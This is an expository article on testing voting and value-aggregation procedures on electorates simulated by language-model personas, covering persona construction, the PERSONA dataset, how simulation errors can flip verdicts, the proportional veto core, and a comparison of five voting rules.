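# Testing value-aggregation procedures on populations simulated by language models

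## Value-aggregation procedures and simulated people

A value-aggregation procedure is any rule or process that turns the preferences or values of many people into one collective output. Voting rules are the oldest examples. Others include a citizens' assembly that deliberates and makes a recommendation, and a computer program that takes several hundred written opinions and drafts a single statement meant to suit everyone. AI researchers study these procedures because a system with millions of users needs a way to decide what to do when their values conflict.

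Trials with real people are slow and expensive, so many researchers first run a procedure on simulated people. They give a language model (an AI system that produces text) a description of a person, and it answers as that person. They repeat this with other descriptions until a whole electorate has answered.

### The missing answer key

Anyone can mark a program that recognises cats in photographs, because somebody knows which photographs show cats. For a collective decision there is usually no such list. Rolland, Aubin and colleagues (2021), in *A Note on Data Simulations for Voting by Evaluation*, give an example with three voters who score two options from 0 to 10:

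| Voter | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 10 |

A and B both prefer X, so X wins a majority vote by two to one. But Y has the higher average score (7.3 against 5) and the higher median (7 against 6), so a rule based on either measure selects Y. Rolland and colleagues call Y a good compromise, since A and B barely distinguish the options while C strongly rejects X. A supporter of majority rule will still favor X because more voters prefer it, and no further fact about the three voters would settle the disagreement.

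A table like this one, with every voter's ranking or rating of every option, is called a preference profile. A voting rule takes a preference profile as input.

Some procedures aim at something harder to define than people's current preferences. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay on what an extremely powerful AI ought to do, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so there is a sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his "volition". A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wished to be. Coherent extrapolated volition is a value-aggregation procedure that extrapolates everyone's volition, including the influence people would have on one another as they matured, and looks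 for points on which the results agree. It considers the strength and clarity of preferences as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent.

In Yudkowsky's box example, anyone can check the extrapolation of Fred's wish by opening the boxes, but most of the extrapolations he has in mind can't be checked so directly. He uses the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he or she is today. At long distance, the present-day person finds the wish incomprehensible, so asking Fred whether the extrapolation got him right doesn't test it. Yudkowsky acknowledges this limit in his own case, writing of the answer he would give after learning and growing, "I cannot tell you specifically the right answer." He also points out that calling a process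 "volition-extrapolating" doesn't guarantee that it extrapolates anyone's volition, since the same label could be attached to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads the waving of the leaves.

Yudkowsky's own safeguard is to trust no design until he sees it work. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and give a single yes or no. The difficulty is deciding what standard the Judge should use. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Many would have recoiled, including most abolitionists, who might have seen interracial marriage and wondered whether ending slavery had been a good idea. Their veto would have blocked some of what their descendants value most.

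People can test a value-aggregation procedure by saying in advance how a decent one should behave and then watching how it behaves on one population after another, even though nobody can mark its output as right or wrong. They can check whether the winner changes when a different random twenty voters turn up, whether 30 per cent of the voters can stop a proposal they all detest, what happens when someone submits a near-copy of an existing option, and how many questions each participant has to answer. Anybody with a preference profile can work out definite answers to these questions. Bad behaviour, such as a winner that depends mostly on who happened to turn up, counts against a procedure whatever the right output may be, though good behaviour does not prove that an output is right.

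### Electorates made of random numbers

Social choice theorists, who study rules for collective decisions mathematically, tested those rules on artificial voters long before language models existed. Rolland and colleagues describe two approaches. One is to prove which properties a voting rule has. The other is to generate artificial voters and count how often a given property or paradox occurs.

The two approaches answer different questions, as the Condorcet paradox shows. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Then a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so whoever wins, a majority prefers another candidate. This example proves that such a cycle can occur, but estimating how likely it is requires an assumption about voters' preferences. In 1952, Guilbaud assumed that every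 ranking is equally likely and that each voter's ranking is independent of everybody else's, which theorists call "impartial culture". With three voters and three candidates, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle, so the probability is 1 in 18.

Others have since proposed less crude electorates. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, went through the papers that three large AI conference series published between 2010 and 2023 and found 163 with experiments on elections. In 130 of them the voters rank the candidates. The four most common ways of generating the rankings were these (many papers used more than one):

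| Model | How it produces a vote | Share of the 130 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | Every ranking is equally likely | 54.6% |
| Mallows | Rankings scatter around one central ranking | 28.5% |
| Euclidean, or spatial | Voters and candidates are random points, and each voter ranks nearer candidates higher | 20% |
| Pólya urn | Each vote already cast makes further copies of it more likely | 15.3% |

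The Mallows model lets a researcher control how much simulated voters agree. The researcher chooses a central ranking *v\** and a number φ between 0 and 1. The probability that a voter has ranking *v* is proportional to φ^κ, where κ is the number of pairs of candidates that *v* and *v\** put in opposite order. Everyone votes alike at φ = 0, and the model becomes impartial culture at φ = 1, with all rankings equally likely. With three candidates and φ = 0.5, about 38 per cent of voters have the central ranking and about 5 per cent have its reverse. To test how a voting rule performs as consensus weakens, a researcher can raise φ in steps and rerun the election at each value.

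Nearly two-thirds of the papers that include experiments on elections use no real-life election, according to *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025). Boehmer and colleagues find it "a bit worrisome" that 16.2 per cent relied on impartial culture alone, which theorists commonly agree is unrealistic. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper on collective consent, still tests its proposals on 600 artificial electorates, alongside data from real people. The impartial-culture elections among the 600 have fifty voters and five candidates each.

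These electorates have three shortcomings for testing a procedure that works with values. Their voters have no opinions in words, because a candidate is only a letter or a point in a square, so a program that reads written opinions and drafts a common statement cannot run on them. The voters also have no arguments, so they cannot give reasons or change each other's minds. Finally, the links between one person's views are either missing or put in by hand. Under impartial culture, a voter who ranks a higher fuel tax first is as likely to rank a lower fuel tax second as last. The version for approval ballots, where voters tick the options they accept, usually has each voter tick each option independently with a fixed probability. Spatial models do link a voter's views, because a person close to one candidate is also close to that candidate's neighbours, but the researcher decides how many dimensions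 the space has and how to scatter people over it.

### Building a simulated person

A persona agent is a language model prompted with a description of one person, real or invented, and asked to answer or argue as that person. Giving the same survey to a thousand persona agents produces a silicon sample, a term from work by Argyle and colleagues. The main design decision is where to get the descriptions.

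The simplest way to create a persona is from demographic attributes, for example by telling the model to respond as a 35-year-old Hispanic woman. A simulated population also needs the right mix of attributes, but census tables often report each one separately. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong when income and insurance are drawn from separate tables: a person who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance. The paper instead starts with census data that record age, sex, race and state jointly, and samples a thousand people for each American state. A language model can then add detail to each record. It may choose income, education and occupation from fixed lists of categories, go on to describe political affiliation and favourite pastimes in its own words, or write a free portrait with no template.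 Each addition makes the person more specific, but also means that more of the description comes from the model and less from the census.

In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) try to base the additions on evidence. Their system searches published social science for findings relevant to the task, builds a graph of which traits depend on which others, and samples simulated people from that graph.

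Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, condition the model on an open-ended life story, which is a richer source than a list of attributes. They generate the stories with base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been further trained as assistants, because they think the further training suppresses most human diversity. Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Anamnesis*, have since turned the method into a website where social scientists can run surveys without writing code. The base model receives questions from the American Voices Project, an interview study, and continues the text with an imaginary person's answers, which run to several paragraphs about upbringing, work and outlook.

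Nobody has decided in advance how old this person is or how he or she votes. The researchers find out afterwards. They put a multiple-choice question about age, say, to a model that has the story in front of it, and record the probability of each answer. A story therefore carries a set of likelihoods where a census record carries facts. The site holds 35,000 stories. When a user asks for voters aged 25 to 44 with a college degree, evenly split between the parties, the software treats the request as a matching problem: it fills each slot with one story, uses no story twice, and makes the overall fit as good as it can. (For matched samples of this kind the limit is fifty people. A simpler method, which ranks the stories by how well they fit the request, can search the whole pool.)

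A researcher can interview a real person at length, place the transcript in the prompt, and ask the model to answer as that person. The result is a digital twin, a persona agent built from detailed data about one real individual. The researcher can check the twin's answers against the real person's, which is impossible with an invented persona. But this approach gives up much of what simulation was supposed to save. Li and colleagues note that collecting such data takes money, time and staff, and that privacy rules apply to all of it.

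Fine-tuning on survey data changes the model itself, so the prompt can stay short. The researcher continues the model's training on a survey that thousands of people have already answered. In one common form, the model receives a description of a group and a question, and learns to assign each answer a probability close to the share of the group that chose it. This requires a suitable survey and a model that the researcher can train, which rules out many commercial models. Researchers can also combine methods, for instance by giving life stories to a fine-tuned model.

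### The PERSONA dataset

Building a population from scratch for every experiment is a nuisance, and it makes results hard to compare. Several researchers therefore draw on a ready-made one, which Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, published as a test bed for AI systems that have to serve people with differing values. It contains 1,586 invented Americans. (The paper's conclusion divides them into groups of 1,000 and 568, which comes to 1,568, but the number of answers in the dataset fits the higher figure.)

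Each persona starts from individual-level data in the American Community Survey, which keeps each respondent's attributes together. The researchers then used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the work began, to check the profiles for contradictions, and discarded the roughly 8.5 per cent that failed. They assigned scores for the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) using probabilities from a published personality inventory. They took values, quirks and mannerisms from a list they had compiled by hand, and used GPT-4 to complete the open-ended parts. Each persona has 33 attributes in all, including ancestry, veteran status and how the person spends their free time.

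One of the two examples in the paper is a 73-year-old woman who was born in the Philippines and is now a naturalised citizen. She is married, has a bachelor's degree, used to work in management, and has an income of $178,900. The record lists her openness and extraversion as "extremely high" and her agreeableness as "low". She is a liberal, a Democrat and a Christian, gardens well, and uses her hands when she talks. The other example is a ten-year-old girl who hums while concentrating and whose field for political views lists her as too young to have any.

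The dataset also includes opinions attributed to the personas. Castricato and colleagues took 3,868 questions on contested subjects from PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people around the world. GPT-4 answered each question without any information about who was asking, then rewrote the answer to suit a particular persona. The researchers assumed that the persona would prefer the rewritten version, and recorded 317,200 such pairs without first testing this. When they did have a model play the persona and choose, it picked the rewritten answer 96 per cent of the time.

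### From a description to a row in a table

A persona agent can answer in several formats, and the best choice depends on the procedure being tested. In a forced choice, the prompt contains the description, a question and a short list of answers, and the model has to pick one. A rating is a number, such as agreement from 0 to 10, and preserves the intensity that separates voter C from voters A and B in the three-voter example. A ranking puts all the options in order but loses the intensity. Free text suits procedures that take written opinions as input. Li and colleagues use a separate prompt for each question, while the Anamnesis platform asks questions in a series and keeps each persona's earlier answers available to the model, so it can take a persona's opposition to a tax into account two questions later.

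*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses the PERSONA dataset to compare ways of choosing a common statement. It documents every step, so one of its simulated voters can illustrate the whole process. She is a 72-year-old widowed nurse, white and of Irish descent, who was born in Missouri. She still works in a nursing home and has an income of $135,500. She is Catholic, Republican, conservative and extremely agreeable, with a soft voice and a collection of vintage medical equipment. She is one of the 815 personas left after the researchers removed the minors from the dataset's group of 1,000. For each run, they drew 100 voters from this pool.

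GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap model, first writes a statement for the nurse. Its prompt contains her full record and a topic, such as what should guide laws on abortion. The statement must be two to four sentences long and reflect her background and values while looking for common ground. It may not use the first person or mention who she is. The model writes one statement for each of a hundred personas, and these become the options on the ballot.

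Next she votes, and this step proved difficult. When Chooi and colleagues showed the model all hundred statements and asked for a ranking, it often returned them in the order presented, or in reverse, so very different personas cast nearly the same vote. Asking for a score for each statement worked no better. With the model set to reason at more than the minimum level, the correlation between the final ranking and the order of presentation was about −0.95 or stronger, which is close to a reversal of the list. Showing two statements at a time would have been more careful, but it takes some 660 comparisons per voter.

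They settled on a compromise in which the model receives all hundred statements, each labelled with a four-letter code, and picks the nurse's ten favourites and ten least favourites. Those twenty are removed, and the process repeats until twenty remain, which the model ranks directly. Five rounds give a complete ranking. In a trial, a hundred personas produced 98 distinct rankings, and the correlation with presentation order fell to 0.04.

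The nurse's ranking is one row of a table with a hundred rows and a hundred columns, called the preference profile. A voting rule uses only the rankings, not her religion, her job or which statement was hers. In the experiment, the researchers give the rule only how twenty randomly chosen voters ranked twenty of the statements, and they hold back the full table to judge the result. If the nurse is among the twenty voters and the rule is the Borda count, her favourite of the twenty statements gets 19 points, the next 18, and so on down to zero. The statement with the highest total across all twenty voters wins. If a procedure writes a new statement, the researchers run the ranking rounds again so that each of the hundred personas can add it to their ranking.

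### What makes simulated people attractive

Chooi and colleagues estimated that even the two-at-a-time method would cost about $8.25 for a profile of a hundred voters and a hundred statements. Their plan covered six topics, ten repetitions and three kinds of electorate, which makes 180 profiles and $1,485. They thought that was too expensive and chose the ranking in rounds instead. The cost is still low compared with paying survey respondents, since a single profile would require a hundred people to make 660 comparisons each. Simulated people are also cheap to create. Ye and colleagues put the cost of constructing personas at under 50 cents per task.

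Simulated people also make tests easier to repeat. Castricato and colleagues make this their main argument against relying on PRISM, whose participants were real, because a researcher with a new algorithm cannot test it on the same respondents under the same conditions. With a stored preference profile, a researcher can run ten voting rules on the same hundred voters, so any difference in outcome comes from the rules. Answers to new questions are somewhat less reproducible, since language models usually generate text partly at random and companies retire old versions. The Anamnesis platform partly addresses this by saving every survey's settings at launch, including the model, the selection of people and the method of answering.

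Simulation also lets researchers change one attribute of a person and keep the rest fixed. Experiments on human beings can't do this, because nobody can give a person a different religion and leave the rest of their life as it was. To test how much each attribute mattered, Castricato and colleagues built forty personas with three attributes each, then copied them and gave each copy a fourth, such as a religion or a type of disability. Both sets judged answers to the same twenty questions, and the researchers measured how often each original agreed with its copy, correcting for chance agreement. Any disagreement beyond what the model's own randomness produces must come from the added attribute.

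Researchers can also design whole electorates. Besides their mixed population, Chooi and colleagues assembled one of only conservatives and another of only progressives, to see how procedures perform with voters unlike the general public. A recruiter could perhaps assemble these from real people. But voting theorists also use as a reference point an electorate split into two equal halves with exactly opposite rankings, and no recruiter could find one that was also matched for age, income and religion. With personas, a researcher can write the hundred descriptions in an afternoon, but the voters' behavior depends on the model. Chooi and colleagues selected their conservatives by searching the ideology field of each record for terms such as "traditional", "family values" and "small government", so what a hundred such people think about abortion depends on how the model interprets those terms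 and the rest of the record.

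## Which errors in a simulation change the verdict on a procedure

Every simulated electorate gets something wrong about real voters, but many errors make no difference to a comparison between procedures. Suppose a language model simulates the three voters who scored options X and Y, and makes every score one point too low. Y still has the higher average and the higher median, and X still wins the majority vote. But the error does change the result under a fourth rule, where each voter approves every option they score at 5 or more. Y beats X by three approvals to two with the true scores, but with the lower scores voter A no longer approves Y, and the options tie.

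A model can predict most voters' preferences correctly and still get the winner wrong. Suppose 52 of 100 voters prefer X to Y, and the model predicts 95 of the 100 correctly. If all five errors are among X's supporters, Y wins the simulated vote by 53 to 47. If the model instead errs at the same 5 per cent rate in both camps, X still gets nearly 52 votes on average.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this for economists who use model outputs as data. Knowing that a model's error never exceeds some small amount limits the bias in the researcher's estimate but does not eliminate it, because the errors may correlate with what is being studied. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, give the example of a study relating donations to political affiliation. If the model's guesses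 are slightly high for one party and slightly low for the other, its average error can be zero while the estimated gap between the parties is wrong. They also cite a test in which labels that were 90 per cent accurate produced an estimate biased by roughly 30 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

A trial of two procedures measures the difference between them, so the dangerous errors are those that help one procedure more than the other.

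### Identical polls, different electorates

Suppose polls on three issues each find 60 per cent in favour and 40 per cent against. Deciding each issue by majority vote gives three yeses. How fair that is depends on whether the same people lose each time, which the polls don't show.

| Issues on which a voter loses | The same 40% oppose everything | Views on the issues are independent |
|---|---|---|
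| None | 60% | 21.6% |
| One | 0% | 43.2% |
| Two | 0% | 28.8% |
| All three | 40% | 6.4% |

The last figure is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4. The average voter loses on 1.2 issues in both electorates, so even a measure of average satisfaction does not show the difference. The same three polls are compatible with anything from 0 to 40 per cent of voters losing every time.

A rival to majority voting lets the losing side have its way on the third issue, so that the outcome is yes, yes, no. This is fairer in the first electorate, because the share of people who lose on every issue falls from 40 per cent to zero. In the second electorate that share rises from 6.4 per cent to 9.6 per cent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6), since the people who lose on every issue are now those who wanted no, no, yes. A researcher whose simulation matched all three polls exactly could still recommend the wrong procedure.

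Simulations misrepresent the correlations between people's views on different issues, partly because they often use a separate prompt for each question. Only the description then connects a simulated person's answer on taxes to their answer on immigration. Among people with identical descriptions, this method makes views on different issues independent.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, gave the model a few of each respondent's earlier answers and still found a large gap between simulated and real respondents. They took a hundred questions from each of two American surveys, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies, and treated each respondent's full set of answers as a point. Their score is the distance within which 95 per cent of real people have a simulated neighbour, divided by the distance within which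 95 per cent have another real person as a neighbour. A score of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another human sample would, and higher scores are worse.

| Source of the simulated respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real distribution for that question | 1.16 | 1.25 |
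| A statistical model that also reproduces correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The second row is essentially the independent electorate from the three-issue example, and all six models did worse than that. The comparison favors the two statistical methods, since they use answers from the same people they have to match. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore also adjusted the models' answers so that each question had the human distribution, which improved the scores past the second row but left them well short of the third. Their main runs used fairly small models with reasoning at its lowest setting, which a researcher with a thousand personas is likely to choose because it is cheap. Larger models and longer reasoning brought some scores close to the second row or below it, but no setting they tried reached the third.

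The direction of the error matters as much as its size. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of synthetic survey respondents, finds that survey items correlate more strongly in answers generated by models than in answers from humans. When the same kind of model is used as a "decision model", which returns a probability for each possible answer, much of the correlation structure disappears. In the three-issue example, correlations that are too strong exaggerate the number of people who always lose and so favour the rival procedure, while correlations that are too weak understate that number and make majority voting look better than it is. A researcher could therefore reverse the verdict by changing how the model returns its answers.

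The usual check compares simulated averages with published ones, so it detects none of these errors. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports that asking a model directly about the whole population can match published survey results better than simulating a panel of personas does. A good score on this check is therefore no evidence that the individual simulated respondents are realistic.

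### Minorities that vanish and minorities that close ranks

Many people would say that a procedure for finding common ground should not choose something a sizeable minority detests. The economist Hervé Moulin made this precise in 1981 with the proportional veto core, the set of options that no group of voters is entitled to block. A coalition blocks option A if there is a set of other options that all its members prefer to A, and

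share of options in that set > 1 − the coalition's share of voters.

Suppose there are ten options, and 30 per cent of voters all prefer the same eight to A. They block A because the share of options they prefer to it (0.8) is greater than the share of voters outside their group (0.7). The rule can be understood as letting every group strike out options in proportion to its size. This group may strike out three of the ten, and A is among its members' bottom two, so they can strike it out.

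The group prefers eight of the ten options to A, so it can block A if it has more than 20 per cent of the voters. Suppose its real share is above that level, but the simulation shrinks it to 10 per cent. The group would then have to prefer more than 90 per cent of the options to A in order to block it, so A passes, and a procedure that chose A gets undeserved credit for finding common ground. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the real group is 10 per cent of the voters and the simulation inflates it to 30 per cent, the simulated group blocks an option that the real group has no right to block, and the researcher marks down a sound procedure. Smaller errors may do no harm. If the group's real share is above 20 per cent, a simulation that puts it at 25 per cent gives the right answer even if that figure is slightly off.

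Chooi and colleagues use a graded version of this test. They add a tolerance, ε, to the right-hand side of the inequality and find the smallest ε at which nobody can block the option. In the example, A needs a tolerance of 0.1, since 0.8 is then no greater than 0.7 + 0.1. If the simulation shrinks the group to 10 per cent, A needs no tolerance and looks like perfect common ground. Smaller errors also change the graded score. At 25 per cent it is 0.05, half its true value, even though the yes-or-no verdict is still right.

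A coalition must be large enough, and its members must also agree. Simulations tend to misrepresent this agreement in two ways, which push the verdict in opposite directions. In homogenization, simulated people differ from one another less than real people do, so members of a minority move towards the general view and the coalition disappears. In flattening, the model presents the members of a demographic group as alike, which can create a coalition that doesn't exist. Suppose 30 per cent of voters are religious conservatives, but only half of them really rank A near the bottom. That 15 per cent of the electorate can't block A, since 0.8 is less than 0.85. If the model gives every religious conservative the stereotyped opinion, all 30 per cent agree and they block A.

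Both errors can occur in one simulation. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, describe simulations that include more of an under-represented group but portray it as a homogeneous stereotype, so there is plenty of variety between groups and little within them. The statistician Ben Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, similarly observes that silicon samples can reproduce each category's average answers while containing no diversity within the categories. He leaves open whether the fault lies with the model or with the questions. The cause hardly matters for the veto test, because in either case the simulation creates vetoes by making a group unanimous when its real members are not.

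Even careless slips can change the verdict. If coalition members making up 12 per cent of the population mistakenly rank A above one of the eight options, the remaining 18 per cent are too few to block A, and the full 30 per cent now agree on only seven options, which is also too few. Random slips would largely cancel out in a poll average, but in the veto test they weaken a real coalition, because it needs all its members to agree.

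Very small groups are the most exposed to simulation errors. Chooi and colleagues imagine a language model that writes a neutral statement 99 times out of 100 and otherwise writes an insult to some minority. Because the minority prefers 99 per cent of the statements to the insult, it can block the insult with just over 1 per cent of the voters. (Under the Schulze rule, a voting method built on majority comparisons, the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it and the 99 neutral statements are interchangeable to the voters.) A minority of 2 per cent can therefore veto the insult in the full population, but a random sample of a hundred voters will contain fewer than two of its members about 40 per cent of the time, and then it loses the veto. This would happen with real people too, and a larger sample fixes it, but not if the model plays the members of that minority as people who don't mind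 being insulted.

When the personas also write the options, as they do in Chooi and colleagues' experiment, shrinking a group from 30 per cent to 10 per cent of the personas also shrinks its statements from 30 per cent to 10 per cent of the ballot. Suppose the ballot had 100 statements and the group preferred 80 of them to A: all 30 of its own and 50 of the 70 others. After the shrinkage, the group not only has fewer voters but also prefers a smaller share of the statements to A, about 74 per cent.

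### A thousand voters worth twenty

One model usually simulates every voter, so if it misrepresents what moderate conservatives think about abortion, it does so for all of them. Such shared errors don't cancel in a large panel the way most independent errors would.

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for samples whose members resemble one another, and it applies here. Let each persona's answer differ from the right one by an error with variance s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two personas. The average error of n personas then has variance

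s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With independent errors the variance would be s²/n. Comparing the two gives the effective sample size, the number of independent respondents who would be as informative as the panel:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Personas | Effective size if r = 0.01 | Effective size if r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 20 |

If the correlation r between personas is 0.05, a thousand personas are equivalent to about twenty independent respondents. Adding more personas cannot raise the effective sample size above 1/r. In a close vote, twenty independent respondents give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, compared with 3 for a thousand. In comparisons with opinion surveys, extra agents likewise barely reduce the error.

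The usual confidence interval does not account for r, so it keeps narrowing as personas are added. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give the example of a question to which 40 per cent of real people and 60 per cent of simulated people would answer yes. With six simulated answers or fewer, the interval is too wide to be useful. From about eighteen onwards, it is narrow enough around 60 per cent to exclude the true figure of 40 per cent. They propose taking similar questions that real people have already answered and finding the largest number of simulated answers that can be used before the intervals miss the human results too often. That number measures how many people the model is worth on questions of that kind.

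Using several models would help if their errors were independent, but Ludwig and colleagues doubt that they are. Different prompts to the same model surely give correlated answers, and different models share much of their training data.

Errors shared by all personas matter less when comparing procedures than when estimating opinion, because some of them cancel. If every persona rates every statement half a point too high, both procedures' winning statements gain half a point and the difference between them stays the same. Errors that depend on the kind of statement do not cancel. Suppose the model playing the voters overrates smooth, balanced prose. A procedure in which an AI drafts a new statement will then beat one that picks from statements people wrote, whether or not real voters would agree. Adding personas makes this false lead look more certain.

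### How much fidelity each use needs

The features of a population that a simulation has to get right depend partly on the procedure. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, distinguish several ways in which simulated answers can match human ones, including their average, their spread, the correlations between questions, and how far they move in response to an experiment. A rule that picks the option with the highest mean score depends mainly on the averages. The veto test depends on the spread, especially on people at the extremes, and the three-issue comparison depends on the correlations. A trial of deliberation needs simulated people who change their minds about as much as real people do. Kutzner and colleagues add that a simulation can also fail by being too consistent. When surveys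 ask people about their satisfaction with life in general and with one specific domain, the answers correlate at about 0.32 with the questions in one order and 0.67 in the other, and personas that don't show this kind of order effect represent people poorly.

The purpose of the test matters even more. Finding bugs needs almost no fidelity. If a program crashes on a blank ballot or drops the last ten statements from a long list, it will do so whoever the simulated voters represent. Chooi and colleagues had to eliminate a bug of this kind, rankings by list position, which would have been unacceptable whatever real Americans were like. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) otherwise urges caution about synthetic respondents, but describes them as potentially suitable for pretesting question wording and suggesting hypotheses to test on people.

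The simulated electorate in a stress test must be plausible, but it doesn't have to match the real one. A researcher who doesn't know how views on the three issues are linked can run both procedures with strong links, weak links and none, and report where the verdict changes. Hullman and colleagues suggest a similar method for planning experiments, in which researchers simulate data with little to high correlation between the variables and check whether the analysis holds up. A failure found this way is a real weakness if the electorate is plausible, but the simulation doesn't show how often it will occur. Passing is weaker evidence, because the researcher has tested only the kinds of people the model can simulate.

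Ranking procedures is harder. In *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, Kang (2025) proves that, for the methods being compared, replacing people with personas is equivalent to changing the test population, such as from New York to Jakarta, if and only if two conditions hold. Each method must receive only an overall score, never individual answers, and the score must depend only on what the method submits, not on which method submitted it. A voting rule needs individual ballots as its input, so it can meet the first condition only if other voters judge the result. Kang also calculates how many independent persona evaluations it takes to tell two methods apart, but these evaluations only show which method does better with the personas. Someone choosing a procedure for people still has to show that the ranking is the same for them.

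The verdict is most likely to be the same for simulated and real people when the gap between the procedures is large. Hullman and colleagues describe four simulated experiments in which a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects. They also cite a replication of 156 published studies in which, depending on the model, up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant among humans were significant in the simulation. They conclude that rankings from simulated people are "coarser" than they look, and that only trial and error against human data can show by how much. A procedure that wins by a wide margin in many different simulated electorates is a reasonable candidate for a human trial, but a narrow win is very weak evidence that a procedure is better.

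Predicting the outcome of a procedure, such as which statement a town would choose or what share of residents would accept it, demands the most from a simulation. A single total can sometimes be predicted without realistic individuals. Recht notes that experts often forecast elections from economic growth and presidential approval without talking to any voters. But a voting rule needs the whole preference profile. If the question is whether residents will abide by the result, Kutzner and colleagues would object that matching survey answers is the wrong test, because people often don't do what they say they will. They also complain that researchers often cite evidence from exploratory uses to support predictive ones. Ludwig and colleagues say that relying on simulated answers alone, whatever the question and population, requires those answers to match human answers exactly in every case. Otherwise,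 they advise collecting at least some answers from real people and using them to correct the simulated ones.

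## Voting and selection rules tried on simulated people

Chooi and colleagues ran five voting rules on their persona electorates to see which finds common ground. Each rule picked a winning statement from a sample of twenty voters and twenty statements, and the researchers scored the winner with the graded veto test on the full hundred voters and hundred statements. The score, called the "critical epsilon", is the tolerance ε a statement needs to pass the test, so lower is better and zero is perfect. (One sentence in the paper has this backwards, as the definition and results show.) The design has six topics, ten electorates per topic and four samples per electorate, which gives each rule 240 elections, 40 of them on abortion.

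### How the five rules choose

Plurality elects the statement with the most first choices. Instant-runoff voting drops the statement with the fewest first choices, passes those ballots to each voter's next choice, and repeats until one statement is left. The Borda count gives each statement points for its position in every voter's ranking and adds them up. The Schulze rule compares statements two at a time and elects a statement that beats every other by a majority. If the majorities run in a circle, as in the Condorcet paradox, the rule compares chains of majorities and rates each chain by its narrowest majority.

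Veto by consumption, a less familiar rule from Egor Ianovski and Aleksei Kondratev, treats each statement as a cake of the same size. The voters all eat at the same speed, and each eats whichever remaining cake they like least. The statement whose cake lasts longest wins.

Two electorates of twenty voters each show how much these rules' results can differ. In the first, eight voters rank the options A, C, B, seven rank them B, C, A, and five rank them C, B, A. In the second, eleven voters rank the options X, Y, Z and nine rank them Y, Z, X.

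| Rule | Winner in the first electorate | Winner in the second electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | X |
| Instant runoff | B | X |
| Schulze | C | X |
| Borda | C | Y |
| Veto by consumption | C | Y |

In the first electorate, plurality picks A although twelve of the twenty voters rank it last. Instant runoff eliminates C first because it has too few first choices, although nobody ranks it last. In the second electorate, the Schulze rule also chooses badly by the standard of the veto test. It elects X because a majority prefers X to each of its rivals. But nine voters, 45 per cent of the total, prefer both rivals to X. The test lets them block X because the two rivals make up 0.67 of the options, which is more than the 0.55 of voters outside the group. X has a critical epsilon of about 0.12.

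Under veto by consumption, the eleven start by eating Z and the nine start by eating X. Z runs out first, with a little of X left. The eleven then move on to Y, but the nine finish X long before Y is gone.

### Results on six topics

The table gives the average critical epsilon for three of the topics. "Random pick" is the average for a statement drawn at random from the hundred.

| Rule | Abortion | Share of abortion results below 0.01 | Electoral College | Trust in elections |
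|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 95% | 0.0000 | 0.0014 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 87.5% | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 75% | 0.0040 | 0.0033 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 65% | 0.0233 | 0.0050 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 45% | 0.0460 | 0.0128 |
| Random pick | 0.0609 | 58% | 0.0108 | 0.0072 |

The five rules ranked in this order on all six topics, and plurality did worse than a random pick every time. With twenty statements and only twenty voters, a statement can win with two or three first choices, whatever the other voters think of it. Strongly partisan statements are also more likely than bland ones to be somebody's favourite, which probably explains why plurality did worse than chance.

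Veto by consumption had an advantage because it always elects a member of the proportional veto core of the ballots it receives, and critical epsilon measures distance from the full electorate's core. A supporter of majority rule, who thinks X should win the second small electorate, has no reason to accept this scoring. The experiment does show that veto by consumption could score this well after seeing a fifth of the voters and a fifth of the statements.

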